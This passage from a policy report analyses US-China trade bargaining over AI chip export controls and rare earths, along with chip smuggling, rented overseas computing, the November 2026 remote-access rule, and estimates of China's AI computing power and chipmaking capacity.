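The magnet restrictions had a much larger effect. On 4 April 2025 China began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. This measure did the most to loosen American technology controls, although China introduced it in response to the tariffs President Trump had announced two days earlier. Officials could restrict exports without a ban by processing applications slowly. *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how they delayed licences even after the two countries agreed a truce in Geneva on 12 May, while American manufacturers began to shut down operations.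 Magnet shipments to the United States in May were 93% lower than a year earlier.

The rules China announced on 9 October 2025 were broader, controlling five more rare earths and requiring foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review sales for advanced chipmaking case by case. The licence requirement was China's version of the foreign direct product rule, and it could have reached TSMC and ASML. Trump responded by threatening 100% tariffs and export controls on "any and all critical software", according to NBC News' *U.S. will 'neither be commanded nor controlled' by China, Bessent says*.

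China has also used competition law against American chip companies. In 2020 it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox with conditions. The Congressional Research Service reports that these oblige Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. Chinese regulators have also required chip companies to treat Chinese customers like any others, so a company can break its promises to Beijing by obeying BIS. China opened an investigation of Nvidia a week after the American controls of December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced that the company had violated the 2020 terms.

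The Congressional Research Service interprets that finding as pressure on Nvidia to supply better chips. Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's weaker chips at the time, which fits this interpretation if Beijing objected to them because they were too weak. Whatever its purpose, the open competition case gave Chinese negotiators something they could offer to drop. After the October 2025 talks, the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

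### What Washington gave in return

On 23 May 2025, eleven days after the Geneva truce, BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and other makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. The United States also suspended some sales of jet-engine components. At the time, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, was accusing China of "slow-rolling" the rare-earth part of the truce, according to ICAS (2025), a research institute in Washington.

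Trump and President Xi Jinping spoke on 5 June, and their negotiators agreed on a framework in London within a week. Chinese magnet shipments to the United States rose from about 46 tonnes in May to 353 in June. In early July BIS lifted the software restrictions, which had lasted about six weeks.

The next concession concerned the Entity List, which covered only the organisations it named. In September 2025 the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by listed organisations. The rule would not have covered Honor, which Huawei sold outright, but it would have made it much harder for companies to avoid the restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary whenever BIS listed an old one.

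China announced its wider rare-earth controls ten days after the affiliates rule took effect. The package was probably too elaborate to draft in that time, so officials may have prepared it earlier and waited for an occasion to use it. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend both sets of rules for a year. FXStreet (2025) describes the American suspension as given in return for the Chinese one. Washington also halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and China agreed to resume buying soybeans.

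The suspension has a limited effect on the AI chip controls because sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies need a licence anyway. It mainly affects other goods, such as parts and less advanced tools that a listed chipmaker's subsidiaries can still buy.

### The renewals of November 2026

The affiliates rule was due to come back into force in November 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended its suspension through 10 January 2027 in a notice that gave no explanation (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). On 9 November, the day the US extension took effect, China extended its pause on the rare-earth curbs by two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). It also continued to suspend a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations and separate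 measures against 11 others. *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, traces the decision on those 11 to trade talks in the United States in September.

A week later BIS issued the remote-access rule, which restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

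Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days after that warning. They were friendly and agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations. But the summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). A consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) said it was easier to show results in farm trade than in AI or chip controls. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

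On 24 November China extended another concession, its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, to 27 January 2027. The suspension had been in place since November 2025. The extension came only a week after China threatened countermeasures over remote access, which suggests that it did not want to end the truce over that rule. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users remained in force.

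The November decisions mainly replaced one-year suspensions with two-month ones. Each government can now bring back its restrictions in January by doing nothing. The affiliates rule will take effect automatically unless BIS acts again, so anyone who wants to keep it suspended has to win support for another extension every few weeks.

### Lobbying or retaliation

The US government decided in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, after both Jensen Huang's campaign and the magnet shortage. Officials' explanations don't show which mattered more. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee in June, "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", but a month later described the H20 control as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade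 deal with the magnets", in a Reuters story carried by the Malay Mail (2025). But Fortune (2025) also quoted him as saying that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which was close to Huang's argument.

Each of these statements was convenient when it was made. In June Bessent had to convince senators that he was not trading away security. In July the administration had to explain a reversal, and it sounded better to present it as part of a successful bargain than as a favour to a company.

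If Washington allowed H20 sales in exchange for magnets, it did so late. Magnet shipments had recovered strongly in June, and BIS had lifted the software controls almost two weeks before Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. Huang had met Trump only four days before the announcement, so his lobbying may have mattered more. But it had failed that spring and succeeded only after the trade talks had given officials another reason to agree.

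Other decisions from the same period help to separate the two causes:

| Decision | Strong corporate campaign | New Chinese pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software, July 2025 | No | Yes | BIS lifted a control about six weeks old |
| H20, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, but easing | BIS reversed a control three months old |
| Blackwell, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | No change |
| Affiliates rule, November 2025 | No | Yes | BIS suspended a rule six weeks old |
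| H200, December 2025 | Yes | No | Trump loosened a limit three years old |

Chinese retaliation explains those two decisions far better than commercial pressure does, and it was enough by itself to produce them. The software companies wanted their Chinese customers back, and exporters disliked having to trace who owned each buyer under the affiliates rule, but neither group had a campaign or access to the president comparable to Huang's.

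Chinese retaliation seems to have worked mainly against new restrictions. The software controls and the affiliates rule had each been in force for only a few weeks, and withdrawing them put China back where it had been. Reuters' *Trump-Xi 'amazing' summit brings tactical truce, not major reset* similarly concluded that the Busan deal broadly returned relations to their state before the tariffs of April 2025. China was also pressing for access to high-bandwidth memory, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the deal left the much older controls on it in place.

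The H200 decision went further because it allowed sales of a chip whose level of performance BIS had restricted since 2022. China had already suspended its October rules for a year and was discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so Beijing was hardly demanding the H200. Trump may have wanted to keep relations calm before his planned visit to China, but Nvidia's lobbying and its allies in the White House explain the decision better.

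The H20 has about 15% of the H200's total processing performance. Even if the magnet shortage fully explains the return of the H20, it accounts for only that share of the performance that Nvidia could sell under licence by January 2026. This measure is crude because it ignores memory and the number of chips, and a few decisions by one administration are a small sample. Retaliation may also have had more effect than the table shows, because the Congressional Research Service reports that BIS held back export-control actions during the tariff talks, and nobody outside the government can count rules that officials never issued.

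Huang's lobbying and Beijing's new threat to much of the world's manufacturing had limited effect, since Washington still did not negotiate over Blackwell chips in October 2025. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also shows that Washington could add a major control during a truce, at least when a scandal had made inaction harder to defend at home.

### Whether controls should be bargaining chips

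The traditional American refusal to trade away security controls, which former officials defended, can deter retaliation. If Beijing believes that no concession will remove a control, it gains little by cutting off magnets. Once Washington has traded one control away, China has a reason to respond to the next one by cutting off supplies again. The affiliates rule fits this concern, since China got it suspended within a month of announcing its own rules.

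Bessent responded that Washington lost nothing by negotiating over the H20 because the chip presented no national security issue, Export Compliance Daily reported in August 2025. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's decision four months earlier to ban the chip out of concern about Chinese supercomputers. In June, Bessent himself had cited the ban as proof that the administration was being tough, and called the H20 "a very upper-end chip".

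The case for bargaining is stronger when officials impose controls in order to trade them away. Restrictions on chip-design software were a plausible response to the magnet shortage, and they may have helped to end it, since Chinese shipments recovered while they were in force. When Washington then lifted them, it gave up little that it had held before May. The Corner's *Investment and trade announcements made at Trump-Xi Jinping summit mask tactical truce* argues more broadly for restraint, on the grounds that without a truce, the two countries' use of their chokepoints would have split the world's technology supply chain into two incompatible systems and done both countries great harm.

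The value of the bargain depends on what China gave up, and the two governments have described that differently. In written answers to the Senate Finance Committee, Bessent said the November 2025 deal included a commitment to "eliminate China's export controls on rare earth elements". OSW's *The Trump–Xi meeting. A fragile truce on unclear conditions* (2025), from a Polish think tank, found that Beijing had officially announced only a one-year suspension of its October rules. The White House claimed China had also agreed to remove, in effect, all its controls since 2023. Later events fit Beijing's version better, because China has renewed its suspensions for two months at a time and has not abolished the rules behind them.

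Washington could legitimately use export controls both to protect national security and to gain leverage in trade talks if it kept the two aims separate, for example by announcing from the start that a restriction would end when magnet shipments resumed. So far, BIS has used the same legal powers and cited national security for both kinds of control, so Chinese negotiators can find out which ones are negotiable only by applying pressure.

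## Smuggling and rented computing

Chinese companies have gained access to restricted chips without waiting for trade talks to loosen the American controls. Some bought banned chips that middlemen had smuggled into China. Others rented the same kinds of chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If this estimate is right, the controls have been much looser in practice than the written rule or the licensing record suggests.

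### How restricted chips reach Chinese users

Nvidia sells many of its chips through companies that build them into servers and sell the servers to cloud companies and resellers. Grunewald writes that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has a clear use for and gets them anyway. The servers then go to China, where selling them breaks no law, so dealers can advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 dealers on online marketplaces, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public study of the trade.

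Renting needed no deception, because BIS had long advised that it did not count as an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS repeated this advice in 2014. A company could buy Nvidia servers, install them in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba, provided that neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that ByteDance had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through cloud companies. It also counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, though Chinese tenants would use only part of that.

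Some deals may combine smuggling and renting. Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Grunewald reports that Moonshot disputes the documents.

### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

In an early study, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found smuggling only "to a limited extent" but thought it could grow. By 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had concluded in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls. Its central estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000.

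CNAS estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sold, and Epoch AI later used the same method. For 2024, Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass dealers, which raises the total to about 144,000. Most of the uncertainty is in sales per dealer, because journalists found some dealers who sold dozens of chips a month and others who described deals for thousands.

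Epoch also worked from the other end of the supply chain, adding up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate channels in 2024 and 2025. The total was about 282,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch then reduced to account for possibly false claims and increased to account for undiscovered cases. It assumed that investigators and reporters detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with 25% as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

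The assumed detection rate affects the estimate more than any single case does. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and made up a quarter of everything smuggled, the total would be 600,000. At a detection rate of 10% it would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be less than 190,000.

Epoch combined both methods and estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about three times the computing power of all the H20s that China imported legally before the April 2025 ban. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 for the same period. The three studies broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

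SemiAnalysis published a larger figure on the day Jensen Huang resigned. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker models Nvidia designed for that market. They used their commercial database, which tracks AI chips from production to destination, to look for a gap between the chips that factories ship and those that appear in data centres outside China.

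Three weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) provided supporting trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of the discrepancy comes from differences in how the two record trade. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too much for ordinary servers.

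The trade figures support only part of the claimed 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis identified at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, which would need about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on private data that outsiders cannot check. Some of the trade may also have been legal, since licensed H200s reached China that year and eight-chip H200 servers are expensive too.

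The 1.5-gigawatt figure measures power, so comparing it with the others requires an assumption about which chips are using it. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumed one kilowatt per chip, which is low because the rest of the server also needs power. An H100 server uses about 1.3 kilowatts per chip and a Blackwell server about 1.8, but each Blackwell chip does more than twice as much work. The total would therefore be between 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if all the chips were H100s, and 1.9 million, if all were Blackwells. That is well above Epoch's middle estimate, but Epoch's count stopped at the end of 2025. Epoch estimated that smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 alone, so ten more months could explain much of the difference.

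### What prosecutors have proved

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions in Epoch's database, and no court has ruled on either. The table uses Epoch's figures for the size of each case.

| Case | Alleged H100-equivalents | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | 141,000 | Charged in the United States |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Under investigation, denies smuggling |
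| Aperia | 10,000 | Chief executive on trial in Singapore, pleads not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty plea in the United States |

Epoch could rely on a plea deal for only one of the four, Hao Global, a small Texas company that accounts for 0.6% of the alleged total.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. They allege that he and other employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. The indictment gives details of only $510 million worth, which prosecutors say reached China in April and May 2025. As circumstantial evidence, Grunewald adds that the servers reportedly went to a Bangkok company and would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

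Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, is suspected of smuggling, but its known business was renting out computing capacity. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, and it rented capacity to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. These ties matter legally because a company with a Chinese ultimate parent would have needed a licence to buy the chips.

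The suspicion of smuggling comes mainly from an audit Nvidia carried out in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. It said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Huang said the company had counted every one. If that is correct, Epoch's total of alleged diversions falls from 282,000 to about 171,000.

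More serious claims rest on unnamed sources. Two people who know the former Megaspeed executive at the centre of the affair told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. In late November reporters also reported that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips was at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. The rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it was a licensed sample shipped to Malaysia in 2025, but nobody has confirmed how it got to Shanghai, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

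The investigation has been slow. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, the department inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over, according to a joint statement reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Concern for trade talks may therefore have delayed enforcement as well as new rules.

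### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, leaves most of the old advice on cloud computing in place and instead regulates the chips that go into data centres. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries of those companies, wherever they are. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

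"Significant" means an aggregate TPP above 12 million, either in one data centre or across several that operate as a single system. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s, each rated at 15,832. Three racks of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, with 72 in each, would also exceed the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the H100's computing power, so it would have needed a licence to rent that cluster. It could still have trained V3 below the limit, but in about five months instead of two. The rule therefore hinders the largest models much more than it hinders one like V3.

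If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after it has received the chips, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster points out that the requirement applies even to companies that had no part in the original export, and to American chips inside foreign-made servers.

A separate requirement covers all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing of their chip purchases.

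The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show users. This spares a large and profitable part of ByteDance's business. But the same chips can switch from running a recommender to training a language model within a day, so enforcing the exemption's limits depends on what data-centre operators know about their tenants.

The main deadlines are:

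- 21 December 2026 for shipments that were already on their way
- 19 January 2027 for public comments
- 17 February 2027 for data centres that already serve Chinese companies to obtain a licence, or face future export restrictions

One large gap is that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues note. The rule applies only to exports and to transfers inside foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would extend export controls to remote access.

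### Objections and early effects

SemiAnalysis had argued against this kind of restriction a few days before BIS announced it. Patel and colleagues would rather have Chinese labs rent chips abroad than own them at home. They argue that when labs rent, American companies earn the profits, Chinese developers have less reason to switch to domestic chips, and Washington can see what the labs are doing and cut them off almost at once. They add that American start-ups benefit from the open models and software that Chinese researchers produce on the rented chips.

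The power to cut off access is an advantage, because nobody can remotely switch off a smuggled server. But a lab that loses its rented chips keeps any model it has already trained. Monitoring is also harder than the argument implies, because a cloud company can see how many chips a tenant uses and for how long, but usually not what the tenant is computing. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors in the cloud and chip industries, many of whom stood to lose from the rule.

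The law firm Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "contestable" claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Data-centre operators who relied on BIS's published advice could now face questions about deals they signed years ago.

Nvidia began to restrict rentals before the government did. In early November it told cloud companies abroad to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China. "It will definitely hurt business," one of them complained (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The quota would have forced a company like Megaspeed to change its business, but still let a cloud company earn almost half its revenue from Chinese customers.

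After the rule came out, some sellers went much further than it required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 26 November some had told smaller cloud companies they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule allows small rentals without a licence and larger ones with one. But a seller can't easily check whether a tenant is below the limit, and it loses little revenue by turning away a doubtful customer while Nvidia can sell everything it makes.

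Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Banks paused loans for related data centres, and some operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business. That figure covers barely two weeks, and some of the business may resume once BIS starts granting licences.

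Chinese labs may respond by training models at home and using data centres abroad only to run them. They would then need more chips in China, where smuggled chips were already scarce. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the price of a smuggled B300 rack at $2.8 million before the rule. Beijing could relieve the shortage by releasing the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Together they have nearly as much computing power as Epoch estimates smugglers delivered in two years.

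### Who enforces the controls

BIS is a small agency for this task. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth more than ten times the 2026 figure. In 2025 a single BIS export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. BIS now has to process licences for five more countries and for data centres around the world, under a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

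Fines may not deter smugglers either. The maximum civil fine is generally twice the value of the transaction. If Epoch is right that about a quarter of smuggled chips are discovered, someone who smuggles $100 million of servers faces an expected fine of at most $50 million. Epoch puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the gain before expenses is $50 million to $100 million. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom American or allied police can arrest.

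BIS therefore relies on companies to check their customers. Under the data-centre part of the new rule, an exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is very likely, and prosecutors can infer it when a company deliberately ignores warning signs. The standard protects a seller whose customer lies convincingly, but it also makes violations hard to prove when several companies stand between the manufacturer and the tenant. The licence requirement for the five countries is easier to enforce because it depends only on the destination.

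Companies may also get less help with these checks. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) found that BIS was emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. A large chipmaker can hire its own investigators, but a small cloud company in Jakarta may simply refuse Chinese customers.

Location verification would reduce the need to trust paperwork. A server at a known place sends a coded message that only a particular chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after a round trip of four milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 37 milliseconds. A chip cannot seem closer than it is, because delaying its answer only makes it seem farther away.

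Such a location-checking system could have shown within hours whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were in Malaysia. It cannot locate a disconnected chip, but a chip that stops responding gives investigators a reason to visit. Older chips may lack secure identification. Checking locations also does nothing about rental, because a rented chip is at the location its owner reported.

### How much leakage a regime can bear

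Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's. China's total matters more for judging the controls. If a third of it is smuggled, smuggling has increased the total by half. If Grunewald is right that smuggled and rented chips together supply almost half, they have nearly doubled it.

A policy that aims only to keep the United States ahead can still succeed if China's computing power doubles. An American advantage of twenty to one, for example, would fall to about ten to one. The doubling does more damage if the aim is to slow China. Dario Amodei guessed that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of ability fourfold each year. At that pace, doubling computing power is worth about six months of progress, which is a large part of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes tighter controls would give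 American models.

Relying on smuggled chips probably holds China back more than the total number smuggled would suggest. Smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so a lab gets half to two-thirds as many for its money. Dealers often sell a few hundred at a time, which is enough to run models but too few to train a frontier one. Renting had neither drawback, since a tenant could get thousands of chips in one building, with the manufacturer's support, at close to the market price. Closing the rental route may therefore slow the leading Chinese labs more than stopping the same number of smuggled chips would.

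Keeping chips from the Chinese military, which may need only a few thousand, would require a far tighter regime. Hao Global's 1,776 chips would have met a substantial part of that need. Even if enforcement had stopped 99% of the flow Epoch estimates, 6,600 H100-equivalents would still have reached China by the end of 2025.

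## Whether the controls have slowed China

Even if smuggled and rented chips provide about half of China's AI computing power, the controls may still have slowed it considerably. How much depends on the measure, since China might be short of chips while its factories improve quickly, or lag in manufacturing while its AI models stay close to American ones. There is good evidence that China has far less computing power than the United States and that the controls limit its chipmaking. How much this has held back its models is much less certain.

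### China's stock of computing power

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips from every source it could identify and estimated that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
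| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

In a follow-up, ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power Chinese labs would need to train their models and serve their users. The result was also about 2.8 million, though the author conceded that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

A Chinese government speech, which a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk, put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and an H100 performs 0.989 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. If the speech's figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, which is reasonably close.

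Rented chips are the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, because cloud companies do not publish the number. At the upper end, China would have had several times as much computing power abroad as at home.

ChinaTalk's total was about 14% of the world's AI computing power at the time, or 9% without the rented chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China had about 10%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. China had 18% of the world's AI chips, but they were weaker on average. The United States had acquired 72% of the computing power added since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026.

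Converting that share into a number of chips is harder. Epoch AI figures reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. A tenth of that would be 4.4 million, which looks high. The 1.8 million already in China, plus half a year of Huawei's output and half a year of smuggling at the 2025 rate, comes to only about 2.5 million. The true figure for mid-2026 was probably between the two.

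Chinese sources claim a larger share. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quoted Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%. Wu was probably counting ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

China also has few very large sites, which matter for training frontier models. Only three of the 60 largest AI data centres are Chinese, according to Liang. One of the biggest is Huawei's, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Jensen Huang argues that China can make up for weaker chips by using its abundant electricity to run more of them. Horinger has room for up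 to 286 megawatts of AI equipment, but Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

### What 600,000 H200s would add

The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong give a sense of how much a change in policy could matter. They count as 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents. The stored chips therefore match about 68% of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

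The comparison is similar for memory bandwidth. The H200s could move about 2.9 million terabytes per second in total, and Huawei's 2026 chips about 3.9 million, so the H200s would add the equivalent of about 75% of Huawei's output that year. They would probably add more in practice, because Nvidia's mature software lets developers use more of a chip's theoretical speed. They are also still good enough for frontier work. IFP found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters mainly used chips of the same Hopper generation.

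Releasing the 600,000 chips would raise the computing power inside China by 14% to 24%, depending on which estimate of the existing stock is right. Nvidia makes that much computing power in under ten days, by Epoch's figures.

### Huawei's fall and recovery

Huawei lost access to advanced chips before any other large Chinese company, so its history is the longest test of such a ban. Being added to the Entity List in 2019 did limited damage by itself, because TSMC could still make Huawei's chips. Huawei's revenue reached 891 billion yuan in 2020, and for a few months that year it sold more smartphones than any other company.

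TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule. Huawei's revenue fell 29% in 2021 to 637 billion yuan. The sale of its Honor phone business accounts for part of the fall, but Huawei also had hardly any advanced processors left for the phones it still made.

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made without EUV lithography. "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean more densely packed circuits. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan.

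The ban hurt Huawei badly for about three years but did not destroy it. TSMC had been selling 7-nanometre chips since 2018, so Huawei came back with manufacturing technology that was five years old. To make the new processor, SMIC relied on foreign machines, many of which it had bought legally. The ban on finished chips gave Huawei a reason to work with SMIC, which was able to help because the controls on tools had gaps.

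### Chipmaking in 2026

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030. SMIC can improve a little by exposing each layer more times with its older lithography machines, but this takes longer and causes more defects. Epoch does not expect Chinese companies to make their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

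The defects limit how large a chip SMIC can make economically. If they occur at random, the share of working dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) is roughly:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch illustrates how yield falls as dies get larger, starting from a phone processor of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and only 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them made by TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. By this calculation, the smaller dies roughly double the usable share of each wafer.

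The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC's 5-nanometre process has yields as low as 20% and costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan analysts estimate that turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with three for similar chips from TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

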